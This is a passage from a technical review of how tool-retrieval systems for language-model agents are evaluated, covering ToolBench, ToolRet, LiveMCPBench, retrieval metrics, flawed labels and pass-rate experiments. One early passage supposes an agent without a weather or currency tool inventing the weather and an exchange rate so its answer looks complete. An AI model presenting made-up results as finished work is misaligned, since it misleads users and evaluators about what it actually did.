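# Evaluating language-model agents by executing the tools they retrieve: correctness checks and their reliability

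## How the evaluation runs, from request to verdict

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a request by calling external software, known as tools, usually in several steps, reading each reply before choosing the next call. An agent with access to thousands of tools needs a way to find the few that matter for the request, and researchers test that step in two ways. They compare the selected tools with a list prepared beforehand, or they give the tools to an agent, run it on the request and judge the result. The second method, end-to-end evaluation, is closer to what users care about but more complicated.

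The agent sees a tool as a short record and never sees the code behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification for a widely used standard, describes a weather tool with a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description, and one argument, `location`, which takes a city name or zip code. The model writes out the name and arguments, a program outside the model makes the call, and the reply ("72°F, partly cloudy") goes back into the text that the model reads. Some tools only look up information, while others change something in the world, such as a hotel's list of bookings.

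Pasting all the records into the prompt and letting the model choose is impractical, mostly because of their size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, merged the tools of some thirty existing datasets into one library of 43,215, with documentation averaging about 175 tokens per tool (a token is a word or part of one). Pasting that library would take roughly 7.5 million tokens for every request. Tools in commercial use can have even longer documentation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five common services.

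Choosing the right tool also gets harder as the list grows. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses less reliably once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. That figure comes from the documentation of a feature built to fix the problem, but academic researchers make a similar argument. In *Tools Are Not Islands*, Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026) expect that selection will still be necessary as context windows grow, because models make poorer use of information in prompts beyond some tens of thousands of tokens. The research they cite for this dates from 2023, so the threshold may be different for current models. Sending millions of tokens with each request would still add cost and delay.

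A retriever first takes the request, searches the library and returns a small set of tools. Older retrievers rank tools by the words they share with the request. Most newer ones use a neural encoder to turn the request and each tool's text into vectors, rank the tools by how closely their vectors align with the request's, and return the top *k*.

### A trip to Tokyo

Hong and colleagues work through an example in which a user is flying from Chicago to Tokyo for five days next month and wants four things: round-trip flights, a hotel near Shinjuku, the weather for those dates, and a budget of 2,000 US dollars converted into yen. The annotated tools, which the benchmark marks as right for this request, are Flight, Hotel, Weather and Currency. A retriever trained for this task scores six candidates as follows and returns the top four.

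| Tool | Similarity to the request | Annotated | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| CheapFlight | 0.89 | no | yes |
| FlightTracker | 0.87 | no | yes |
| Hotel | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| Weather | 0.55 | yes | no |
| Currency | 0.32 | yes | no |

The agent gets three flight tools and a hotel tool, which together cover half of the annotated set. Words about flying dominate the request, so flight tools score high. Once Flight is in the set, a second flight tool adds almost nothing, but this retriever scores each tool separately and cannot take that into account. Returning six tools would fix this case if no other tool outscored the missing ones, but that is unlikely in a library of thousands.

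The example comes from ToolBench, the dataset behind much of the work in this field. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built it from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. They started with 53,190 services, threw out those that failed, responded slowly or returned junk, and kept 16,464 in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather. (They call each service an API and reserve "tool" for a bundle of related APIs, 3,451 in all. What the agent calls is the API, and later papers mostly call that the tool.)

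Qin and colleagues generated the requests with ChatGPT rather than collecting them from users. They sampled a few services at a time, typically from the same category, and prompted ChatGPT to invent requests that would need them and to name the relevant ones. This produced nearly 200,000 pairs of a request and its annotated tools. These tools therefore come only from the services ChatGPT was shown, not from a search of the whole library for everything that would have worked. Hong and colleagues note that other sets of tools may be feasible. CheapFlight, for example, might also find the Tokyo flights.

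### What the agent does with the tools

In ToolBench's format, the agent then writes a short thought, the name of a service and the parameters. It receives the reply and repeats the process. Long replies are trimmed to 1,024 tokens. The run ends when the agent calls a special function named Finish, either to submit a final answer or to give up.

For the Tokyo trip, the first call would go to Flight, with the two cities and the dates. If the agent gets the year wrong, the Model Context Protocol lets the service send back an ordinary reply marked as an error, such as the specification's own example, "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." The agent can read that, fix the date and call again. Calling a tool that does not exist produces a different class of error, which models are less likely to recover from.

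The agent handles the hotel next. It then reaches the weather and has no tool for it, and the two spare flight tools don't help. It might tell the user this, or it might describe Tokyo's usual weather at that time of year and convert the dollars at a rate from its training data, which will make the answer look complete.

The trajectory is the full record of a run, including every call, every reply and the final answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) formalises the set-up. A task consists of a request *q*, a starting state *s*₀ of the databases and files involved, a set of available tools *A* and an expected outcome. The agent produces a trajectory *τ*, and the correctness check *E* turns it into a verdict *E*(*τ*), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If *H*(*τ*) is the verdict of an expert who has read the whole trajectory, the check is right about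 that run when *E*(*τ*) = *H*(*τ*). A false pass has *E* = 1 and *H* = 0, and a false fail has *E* = 0 and *H* = 1. The pass rate that benchmarks publish is the average of *E* over all requests. Anyone who reads it as a measure of the agent assumes that *E* and *H* seldom differ, or at least that their differences do not favour one system over another.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the Tokyo request, only the hotel booking creates such a record, which a few lines of code could look up. The other three parts produce only text, and the right text changes from day to day with fares, forecasts and exchange rates, so a stored reference answer would soon be out of date. This is a major reason many benchmarks use a second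 language model as the judge. In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the task, a list of key points that a solution has to satisfy, the trajectory and the tools' descriptions, and returns success or failure.

A strict check gives no partial credit. An agent that finds good flights, books the right hotel and admits that it could not do the rest scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

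### One chain or a tree

Results in later sections depend on how the agent runs, and two methods recur. In the simpler one, ReACT, the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools in a single chain until it finishes. Qin and colleagues saw two weaknesses in ReACT. An early mistake tends to carry into later steps, for instance when the agent keeps calling a service in the same wrong way, and a single chain explores only one of many possible routes.

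Their alternative is a depth-first search. The agent proceeds as before, but when it gives up on a route, the program returns it to an earlier point, shows it what it has already tried from there and instructs it to do something different. The search stops at the first route that ends in an answer, so an agent that never gives up runs a single chain. A textbook version would generate several candidate steps each time and have the model rank them. Qin and colleagues dropped the ranking because it requires many extra model calls and the model usually ranked the first candidate highest anyway.

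With ChatGPT as the agent, the pass rate on ToolBench requests rose from 35.3% with a single chain to 63.8% with the search. Some of that gain came from repeated attempts. When the researchers let the single chain start over until it had cost as much as the search, it reached 44.5%. Because changing how the agent ran shifted the score by 28 points with the same model and tools, pass rates from papers that ran their agents differently are close to useless for comparing retrievers. Hong and colleagues therefore gave every retriever in their comparison the same agent and depth-first procedure.

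The program can rewind the agent's conversation to try another route, but rewinding does not undo changes the tools have made. A hotel room booked on the abandoned route stays booked unless the test environment also restores its earlier state. ToolBench's prompt includes a warning to the agent that state changes are irreversible.

### Searching once or searching along the way

So far the retriever has run once, before the agent did anything, and the agent has had to work with the tools it returned. This is the cleanest arrangement for comparing retrievers, since everything after the retrieval step can stay the same. Shi and colleagues point out that most existing work on tool use skips retrieval and gives the agent a hand-picked set of 10 to 20 tools for each task.

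Newer benchmarks often let the agent search as it works, and most of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026). An agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, passes the records to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions, so a server that needs to track a shopping basket or a half-finished booking now gives the agent an identifier, which the agent must copy correctly into every later call.

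LiveMCPBench is built on this standard, with 95 everyday tasks and 70 servers that offer 527 tools. The agent can search for tools at any point, and each query returns five. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the twelve models in the original test, made about three searches and between five and six tool calls per task. Mo and colleagues let the agent search throughout the task because retrieving tools first and then executing them doesn't work when one tool's output determines which tool should come next, or when a call fails and the agent needs a substitute.

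Searching along the way would probably fix the Tokyo trip example. An agent that notices it can't convert dollars can search for "currency conversion", and with no flight words in the query, the right tool should rank near the top. But the agent writes the queries, and it can write bad ones. Mo and colleagues describe a task to summarise the day's news and save it as a PDF, where an agent may search for one tool that does everything, although the library has a news tool and a PDF tool. Such a failure lowers the pass rate even though the retriever didn't cause it. Some deployed agents nonetheless search along the way. Anthropic's *Tool search* describes the feature as on by default in its agent software.

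### Where a run can fail or be misjudged

A zero on the Tokyo request could have several causes, and the verdict alone does not show which one occurred. Retrieval may have left out Weather and Currency. If all the tools were there, the agent may have misused them. In one LiveMCPBench example, an agent supplies a parameter called "path name" to a tool that expects "path", and Anthropic lists wrong parameters and wrong tool choice among the most common failures. It is also possible that the agent did everything properly but the service failed. Mo and colleagues mention a news service that timed out, after which the agent dropped the task without retrying.

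If the annotation lists Flight but omits CheapFlight, a retriever that returns CheapFlight gets a lower retrieval score, even though the agent may still find the flights and pass. Annotation errors affect the end-to-end verdict only when the check relies on the annotated tools or on a reference solution made with them.

The check can also fail, by accepting an invented exchange rate or rejecting a sound itinerary because of an unexpected format. Researchers have begun to audit these stages, though unevenly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts earlier audits by whether they examined the task material, the graders' verdicts, or the agents' claims about their own work. Even the closest of these audits did not examine the tools themselves. The 2026 audit set out to test whether a call to the hotel service really changes the bookings as described.

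## What retrieval scores measure and what they miss

A retrieval score compares the tools that a retriever returned with the annotated ones. Computing it requires no agent or working service, so scoring thousands of requests takes little compute. Researchers mostly use four such scores. Let *n* be the number of annotated tools for a request, and *h* the number of those among the first *k* returned. For the Tokyo trip, the retriever put Flight first and Hotel fourth and left out Weather and Currency, so *n* = 4 and, at *k* = 4, *h* = 2.

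| Score | Formula | Tokyo trip, *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@k | *h* / *n* | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Precision@k | *h* / *k* | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| NDCG@k | credit earned / credit for a perfect ranking | 1.43/2.56 = 0.56 |
| Completeness@k | 1 if *h* = *n*, otherwise 0 | 0 |

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is the only one of the four that depends on order within the list. An annotated tool at rank *i* contributes 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so Flight contributes 1 and Hotel contributes 0.43. A perfect ranking would have annotated tools in all four places, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 2.56. If Hotel had come second instead of fourth, NDCG would have risen to 0.64, although the agent would have received the same four tools. The discount makes more sense for a person who reads search results from the top and stops early than for a model that receives the whole list.

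Recall and precision are equal here only because *k* equals *n*. For a fixed *k*, precision is recall multiplied by *n*/*k*, so it adds no information beyond recall for any single request. At *k* = 10, the precision for a request with one annotated tool cannot exceed 0.1.

Completeness, an all-or-nothing score, came into use because an agent with only half the tools it needs can seldom do half the task. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in the project tracker Linear and then edit it. If the search tool is missing, the task fails, but recall is still 50%. Such dependencies are common in the optimised toolkits built by Arcade, their employer, where 504 of the 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply. At least two groups proposed the score in 2024, as COMP@k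 in the paper on COLT, a retriever trained to find whole sets of tools, and as Sufficiency@k in *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval*.

The two scores can differ widely. Hong and colleagues cite a retriever fine-tuned on ToolBench with a recall@3 of 68.6% but a completeness@3 of 39.7%. Basic probability explains most of this gap. If a retriever finds each tool with probability 0.686, independently of the others, it finds both tools of a pair 47% of the time and all three of a triple 32% of the time.

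### ToolRet

ToolRet, the benchmark with the library of 43,215 tools, is the broadest test of retrieval. Most of its tools are web services, and the rest are code functions and custom applications. Shi and colleagues drew on tool-use datasets released between August 2023 and December 2024. Most of these datasets were built to test whether a model could call the right tools, so each request already came with a list of those tools, which the researchers used as labels. To reduce repetition, they grouped each dataset's requests by similarity, with as many groups as the dataset had tools, and drew one request from each group, which left 7,615 requests.

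Retrievers did badly on the benchmark. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, reached an average NDCG@10 of 33.83 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a completeness@10 of 32.12. BM25, a decades-old word-matching formula, scored 22.32 on NDCG@10. Using a second model to reorder NV-Embed-v1's results raised its NDCG@10 to 35.51 at best and in some cases lowered it.

Scores rose sharply when Shi and colleagues attached an instruction to each request. NV-Embed rose to 42.71, and a smaller embedding model, gte-Qwen2-1.5B, to 45.96. But GPT-4o could see the target tools when it wrote these instructions. For a request to transcribe audio, the instruction is to "retrieve tools that process audio inputs to produce accurate textual transcriptions", which nearly describes the answer. Much of the improvement probably comes from extra words that match the target's documentation, since BM25, which can't follow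 instructions, gained 14 points while NV-Embed gained 9. Shi and colleagues suggest instead that models trained to follow instructions benefit most. An agent could write a similar instruction, but only if it guessed correctly what kind of tool the library holds.

ToolRet's *Tool-Retrieval benchmark leaderboard* lists only models from the original paper, so it doesn't show later progress. Newer results are scattered across papers and hard to compare. Partee and colleagues report that Arcade's own system returned every annotated tool in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, against 28.8% for BM25. Its average recall@10 was 52.2%, against 44.5% for the best reordering model in Shi and colleagues' results. However, BM25 itself scored 33.2% in Arcade's test software and 28.4% in ToolRet's. Relative to BM25 in the same software, Arcade's system improved recall by 57.2% and the reordering model by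 56.7%, which is nearly equal. After the same adjustment, Arcade's system still leads on how often it returns every annotated tool (67% against 54%).

An average over ToolRet also mixes easy requests with hard ones. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted 7,961 requests in the released data and found that 55% have a single annotated tool, so completeness for those requests just means finding that tool. Zhang split the results by the number of annotated tools, but searched only the tools in each request's source dataset, which is easier than searching the full library.

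| Completeness@10, in % | 1 tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 4 or more | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-base (general embedding model) | 67.2 | 42.6 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 50.7 |
| COLT, first stage (trained on tool data) | 64.2 | 52.5 | 23.4 | 12.9 | 52.3 |
| Language model splits the request first | 66.4 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 52.0 |

The three retrievers have similar overall averages (last column), but the general model beats COLT on single-tool requests and falls ten points behind it when a request needs two tools. The overall average is therefore little help in choosing a retriever for requests like the Tokyo trip. COLT still leads on multi-tool requests, by a smaller margin, when Zhang removes the requests derived from ToolBench, on which COLT was trained.

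### Equivalent tools that count as misses

All four scores treat the annotated set as the only right answer. That is doubtful in a merged library, where a request from one dataset may have suitable tools in another. Shi and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem. They defend their labels by arguing that people in practice choose the single most suitable tool, which is presumably the one originally labelled. They add that tools with the same general purpose differ in detail. For example, a search tool with a language setting matches a request to search news in Chinese better than one without.

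The first argument would be stronger if someone had compared the labelled tools with the alternatives. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* that most dataset builders, including ToolBench's, sample the tools first and then have a model write the request, so the labels do not come from a search for the best tools.

Zhu and colleagues tested the second argument on 7,360 ToolRet requests. A language model first split each request into one sub-request per annotated tool. An embedding model then picked 20 candidates for each sub-request, and GPT-4o-mini compared each candidate's full documentation with that of the annotated tool. The researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to accept a candidate only if it performed the same core operation, returned what the request needed and required no inputs that the request couldn't supply, and to reject it if in doubt.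 Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether the accepted tools would work together.

Even with those conditions, 67.9% of the sub-requests had at least one equivalent tool that the labels omit, so differences in parameters and scope evidently do not justify the labels in most cases. The average request had 5.3 valid sets of tools instead of one. For example, the library has five suitable tools for listing historical events on a given date, but four of them count as misses.

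The size of this distortion is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues rescored eight general-purpose retrievers, giving each the best score it achieved against any valid set, and NDCG@10 rose by 5 to 7 points on average. Some rise was inevitable, because the original label still counted as valid and adding alternatives can only help. Their comparison of trained and untrained retrievers is more informative. With the original labels, retrievers fine-tuned for tool search led untrained models of the same size by 6.4 points (small version) and 7.2 points (large version). With the expanded labels, the leads fell to 4.5 and 3.8 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that 30 to 47% of the reported benefit of fine-tuning is an artefact of the labels.

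The upper end of that range is probably too high. The candidates came from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which is also the untrained model in the larger comparison, so the new labels come from tools that it already ranked near the top. Its scores on custom applications rose by about 10 points, while those of retrievers from outside the Qwen3 family rose by 4 to 7. BM25 had no such advantage, but its NDCG@10 still rose by more than 4 points on custom applications and nearly 10 on web services. The original labels therefore understate what retrievers find, though the exact amount depends on language models' judgements of equivalence.

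### Tools that work only in combination

Recall, precision and NDCG score each tool separately and add up the credit, but the tools in a real set depend on one another. When one tool produces a login token or booking number that another needs, both usually have to come from the same platform, and Zhu and colleagues discarded combinations that broke this rule. A retriever could return a valid tool for every step of the Tokyo trip and still leave the agent unable to finish, for example because the hotel search and hotel booking tools belong to different companies. A tool's usefulness also depends on what else the request involves. Hong and colleagues found that a currency converter and a weather tool appear together in 0.4% of ToolBench's two-tool sets but in 23% of its four-tool sets.

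Zhang measured the effect of such dependencies on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which the 345 requests need between 2 and 12 tools each, with a median of 6. Having a language model split the request before searching raised recall@16 from 19.0% to 41.7%, but completeness@16 only from 2.0% to 3.5%. AnyTool, a much slower method, lets a language model navigate the library level by level and takes about five minutes per request. It reached 75.7% recall but found the complete set for only 30.1% of requests. In 162 of its 241 incomplete sets, the main cause was that it found the tool the request plainly asks for but stopped before finding the tools that supply that tool's inputs.

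Completeness detects this kind of failure, but crudely, because a retriever that finds eleven of twelve tools gets the same zero as one that finds none. Labels that omit equivalent tools also distort completeness more than other scores, because a single unlisted substitute makes the whole set count as a failure. If an agent can search again during the task, a missing tool may require only one extra query.

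### Requests that few people would type

ToolBench's requests are long and precise because the language model that wrote them was shown the tools. Retrievers trained on these requests can learn their style as well as the tools. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers made from a language model by adding one token to its vocabulary for each of some 47,000 ToolBench tools. The model answers a request by generating the token of a suitable tool. On standard single-tool test requests, these retrievers ranked a right tool in their top 50 more than 90% of the time. On 500 shorter, less specific requests for tools from the same library, they did so between 27% and 44% of the time.

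The new requests were not harder for every retriever. BM25's score rose from 27.8% to 32.4% on them, and an OpenAI embedding model's rose from 47.0% to 55.6%. Hathidara and colleagues also retrained one of the retrievers whose scores had collapsed, using requests in the new style. Its score on the new requests rose from 43.8% to 87.8%, while its score on the old ones fell by nine points. This suggests that the change in style was the main cause of the collapse. A language model wrote the new requests too, but three people checked a sample of 100 and largely agreed on which tools matched.

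In *Tool Retrieval Bridge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ToolBench's requests in vaguer language and kept the original labels. Every retriever they tested did worse on the vaguer requests. On requests for several tools from one category, NDCG fell by half for BM25 and by 31% for ToolBench's own trained retriever.

Part of that drop may come from labels that no longer fit the rewritten requests. One of the two sample rewrites in the prompt turns a request for player statistics in Dota 2 and World of Tanks into a request for statistics on top players "in popular games". The annotated tools still cover Dota 2 and World of Tanks, but a tool for another popular game would answer the new request just as well. If GPT-4o followed this sample, some of the rewritten requests can be answered equally well by tools outside the labels, and the test penalises retrievers for returning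 them.

For a third dataset, *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) generated requests for about 2,800 MCP tools in the voices of five kinds of user, from a novice who describes a problem to an expert who names the tool. They report no scores by type of user, which would have shown how much the phrasing matters. They also acknowledge that their requests contain fewer typos, fragments and switches between languages than real ones. Together, the three studies show that wording can change scores by tens of points, but they don't show what the scores would be for actual users, because each study replaced one model's requests with another's.

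### Crowded lists and lucky hits

Returning more tools can never lower recall or completeness, so longer lists tend to score higher on both. NDCG isn't much stricter, since a wrong tool doesn't lower the score if it ranks below the right ones. But the agent has to read the whole list and choose from it. Laddha and colleagues gave three small models one right tool among randomly chosen wrong ones. The models picked the right tool about 98% of the time from a list of 10 and about 88% of the time from a list of 100. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell to 65% with 2,000 tools. Current models are stronger and may cope better.

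The wrong tools that a retriever returns are not random, and they may do more harm than random ones would. In another experiment by Laddha and colleagues, a retriever picked ten tools out of 2,000 and Gemini chose from those ten. BM25 included the right tool for 61% of requests and Gemini chose correctly for 59%, so Gemini almost always picked the right tool when it was available. With a neural retriever the figures were 88% and 76%, so Gemini passed over the right tool about one time in seven when it was available. A retriever that matches by meaning may return wrong tools that resemble the right one more closely. It may also find the right tool for harder requests, and some of Gemini's "wrong" choices could be equivalent tools that weren't listed as correct.

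Long lists also make success likely by luck. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a correction for this. They count a request as a success if at least one relevant tool is in the list, and work out how often a random draw would succeed. For a library of *N* tools with *R* relevant ones and a list of *K*, the chance is

*P*(random) = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

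where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Take 20 tools, 2 of them relevant, and draw 10. The chance of missing both is (10 × 9)/(20 × 19) = 90/380, or 24%, so a random draw finds at least one of them 76% of the time. A retriever that advertises a 90% success rate on this task has done little.

Repantis and colleagues express the advantage over chance in bits, as log₂(*P*(observed)/*P*(random)), so each bit means a doubling of the success rate relative to chance. The retriever with 90% success scores 0.24 bits, and a perfect one would score only 0.39. If two tools in a library of ToolRet's size were relevant, a random list of ten would include at least one of them about once in 2,000 tries, and a perfect retriever would score 11 bits. Luck therefore has little effect on ToolRet scores but a large effect on scores from benchmarks that give the agent a hand-picked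 set of 10 to 20 tools.

Correcting for chance does not change the ranking of retrievers tested on the same library with the same list length, because they all share one random baseline. The logarithm also shrinks the differences between good retrievers. In a test on web passages that Repantis and colleagues analyse, systems with 85.7% and 98.7% recall differ by only 0.2 bits. Counting one hit as success is also a poor measure when a request needs several tools. If the task with 20 tools requires both relevant ones, a random draw of 10 succeeds only 24% of the time, and a perfect retriever scores 2.1 bits instead of the 0.39 it scores when one hit is enough.

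## Whether better retrieval scores mean more completed tasks

Developers improve retrievers so that agents will complete more tasks, but retrieval scores do not measure task completion. The experiments that measure both suggest better retrieval helps a lot when the retriever is poor, and much less once it finds most of the annotated tools. Letting the agent search again during the task seems to help more than improving the first list of retrieved tools.

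### One agent, four sets of tools

An experiment can isolate the value of retrieval by changing only the tools the agent receives and keeping the agent, the requests and the correctness check fixed. Four conditions cover most of what a developer would want to know.

| Tools supplied | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated | Retrieved | What the agent loses by relying on this retriever |
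| Retrieved | Random | What choosing tools for the request adds |
| Random | None | Whether irrelevant tools help or harm |
| None | (no comparison) | How often the agent passes without any tools |

The random tools can come from anywhere in the library, but the list should be as long as the retrieved one, with documentation of similar length. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the effect of prompt length.

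The annotated condition is not a strict upper limit, because a retriever may find a substitute that works better than the annotated tool. The annotated condition also gives the agent every annotated tool and no irrelevant ones, so if the pass rate falls when retrieved tools replace annotated ones, the cause may be missing tools, distracting tools, or both. A fifth condition that mixes the annotated tools with the retriever's wrong choices would separate the two effects.

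In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, Zhang (2026) reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, which are instructions or small programs that an agent can load when needed. The effect of replacing one retriever with another is the change in the agent's probability of passing a request, averaged over all requests. Running the agent with both retrievers on the same requests is enough to estimate this effect. A developer can use the result to choose between the two retrievers for that agent, but not to determine whether either is better than no retriever, since a good retriever can beat a bad one while both make the agent worse than it was without them.

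The result also does not explain why the pass rate changed. A new retriever may find better tools, but it also changes the prompt's length, format and other text. Zhang points out that any of these differences could explain why the pass rate rose along with recall.

A correlation across requests is even weaker evidence, because some requests are harder than others. A request for tomorrow's weather in one city makes the right tool easy to find and the task easy to complete, while the Tokyo trip makes both harder. The retriever's recall on a request would therefore predict success even if the agent never saw the retriever's list.

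Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, ran all four conditions on a different task, retrieving rules instead of tools and giving them to a classifier instead of an agent. The classifier, a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters, read a summary of an airline customer-service conversation and one rule, such as that the agent should not offer compensation unless the user asks. It then decided whether the agent's next action should go ahead, wait for further checks or not happen.

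The retriever chose from 122 statements, including rules and facts about particular bookings. It ranked the designated rule first in only 7% of the 85 test cases. The classifier still did almost as well with the retrieved statement as with the designated rule. Its macro-F1, an average of its scores on the three decisions, ranges from 0 to 1 and was as follows:

| Statement supplied | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
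| Designated rule | 0.60 |
| Top retrieved statement | 0.58 |
| Random wrong statement | 0.32 |
| None | 0.21 |

The difference of 0.02 between the first two rows has a wide 95% interval, from −0.23 to +0.21, because the 85 cases come from only 15 tasks, so a large loss is still possible. The loss grew to about 0.15 with some other training settings. The condition without any statement probably exaggerates the benefit of having one, since the classifier had always seen a rule in training and mostly gave the same answer when the rule was missing.

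The gap between retrieved and random statements is better established, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.44. But few of the retrieved statements could substitute for the right rule. One annotator judged 59 of the 79 misses inapplicable. The retrieved statements resembled the customer's situation much more than the random ones did, so they may have helped by repeating relevant facts. They were also about twice as long, and Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein could not rule out that length explains part of the gap. The study shows that exact match can badly understate how useful retrieved text is, at least for this classifier, but an agent that has to call a tool cannot do much with a tool that merely resembles the request.

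### Where retrieval and task success rise together

Shi and colleagues tested agents that had to call their tools, giving them either the annotated tools or retrieved ones. On ToolBench's single-tool requests, GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% with the annotated tools and 50.6% with tools chosen by the embedding model bge-large. Shi and colleagues then trained several retrievers on more than 200,000 examples, and the retrievers' NDCG@10 rose substantially. They report that the pass rates of both agents that used these retrievers, GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, rose too, by 10 to 20%.

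This is good evidence that replacing a weak retriever helps, but the size of the gain may not carry over to other libraries. The retrievers were trained partly on ToolBench's own training set, which contains the same kind of request as the test. Shi and colleagues also describe the pass rate as a test of whether the model "successfully calls target tools to complete a task". If a task could pass only when the model called the target tools, part of the link between retrieval and success would come from the check itself. A later section covers other flaws in ToolBench's pass rate.

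More recently, *FitText* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used stronger agents to test several search methods on StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench with recorded and simulated replies. The experiment used the 765 requests that the benchmark marks as solvable. In the baseline, the retriever searches once, using the user's words. In the other methods, the agent writes a description of the tool it needs, and the retriever searches with that description.

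| Search method | Pass rate with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|
| User's request, one search | 57.6% |
| One description, one search | 62.1% |
| Description revised after seeing the results | 70.7% |
| Several descriptions at once, with a vote | 77.6% |
| Descriptions evolved over several rounds | 84.3% |

The last method, which Zheng and colleagues call Memetic, starts with five descriptions. It scores each description by how closely the retrieved tools match it, with a penalty for repeating earlier searches. It keeps the better half, combines or rewrites those descriptions, and repeats the process for up to three rounds. The agent can start a new search whenever it needs another kind of tool.

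The large gains came from methods that search repeatedly, while better wording of a single search added little. Using one description raised the pass rate by 4.5 points. Zheng and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier methods from published descriptions. Both improve the search before the agent starts work, and they reached pass rates of 61.1% and 56.8%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute these gains to recovery from mistakes. Their evidence is from runs where the agent's first tool was not an annotated one. On one group of multi-tool requests, the baseline's list contained a correct tool in about 7% of such runs, while repeated searching put one in the top results in 44 to 83%, depending on the method. The agents' first choices were wrong about equally often with every method, so the benefit probably came later in the run.

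The comparison changes more than the retriever. Each new search adds tools to those the agent already has, so the agent sees a longer list and has more chances to find something useful. Zhang raises a similar concern about an earlier method with repeated searches. The 26.7-point gain over the baseline reflects the combined effect of all these differences, including the extra computation.

The package helped stronger agents more, with gains of 16.0 points for Qwen3.6-35B, 18.6 for Gemma4-31B and 26.7 for GPT-5.4-mini. Retrieval may therefore continue to matter as agents improve, although the agent's model also writes the descriptions, so a stronger agent also searches better.

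In LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues had human annotators assign a single cause to each failed run by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly half of the failures were retrieval errors, in which the agent wrote a reasonable query but the search missed a suitable tool. For example, when the agent asked for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3, the search missed a downloader whose documentation described extracting audio tracks.

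Reporting retrieval errors as a share of failures can overstate their effect on the pass rate. The two models completed 75 and 67 of the 95 tasks, which leaves 48 failures in 190 runs. If half of those failures came from retrieval, a perfect retriever would raise the pass rate by at most about 13 points. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of those runs would still fail later for another reason.

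The same benchmark also shows that some changes to a retriever matter little. Mo and colleagues varied the number of tools per search and the embedding model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent.

| Retriever setting | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original embedding model, 5 tools | 78.95% |
| Original embedding model, 1 tool | 64.21% |
| Original embedding model, 10 tools | 78.95% |
| Different embedding model, 5 tools | 76.84% |

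Only the reduction to one tool made a statistically significant difference. Mo and colleagues infer that the bottleneck is the whole approach to retrieval, not the embedding model or the number of results. Alternatively, an agent that searches about three times per task may make up for a slightly worse retriever by trying another query. The two embedding models may also retrieve about equally well on these tasks, which the comparison can't rule out because it reports success rates but not recall.

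### Where higher scores bring little

The clearest mismatch between retrieval scores and task completion comes from Hong and colleagues, who tested retrievers on 600 ToolBench requests with the same agent and search procedure. Their own retriever, HYSET, scores whole sets of tools, while most of the others score each tool separately. HYSET first shortlists 20 tools, 15 for their match with the request and 5 for how well they complement those 15. It then scores all 21,699 possible sets of one to five tools from the shortlist and gives the highest-scoring set to the agent.

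The score of a set of tools *E* for a request *x* is *F*(*x*, *E*) = *F*_set(*E*) + *F*_align(*x*, *E*). *F*_set measures how well the tools go together, and *F*_align measures how well they match the request. *F*_set adds up a term **z**ᵢᵀ**M**ₘ**z**ⱼ for each pair of tools, where **z**ᵢ and **z**ⱼ are learned vectors for the two tools and **M**ₘ is a learned matrix that depends on the number of tools *m* in the set. The same pair can therefore go together well in a set of four and poorly in a set of two, as with the currency converter and the weather tool.

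HYSET learns from both annotated tool sets and execution feedback. For 5,000 training requests, the agent runs with the set that HYSET currently ranks highest, a judge scores the answer, and training reinforces sets that led to success. Hong and colleagues also retrained two of the competing retrievers with the same feedback. The recall and completeness figures below were measured before any training on feedback.

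| Retriever | Recall@5 | Completeness@5 | Pass rate | Pass rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 19.2% | – |
| Contriever | 41.1% | 22.0% | 18.8% | – |
| ToolLLaMA's retriever | 68.9% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| COLT | 77.1% | 69.0% | 63.5% | – |
| ToolRerank | 80.7% | 69.9% | 63.4% | – |
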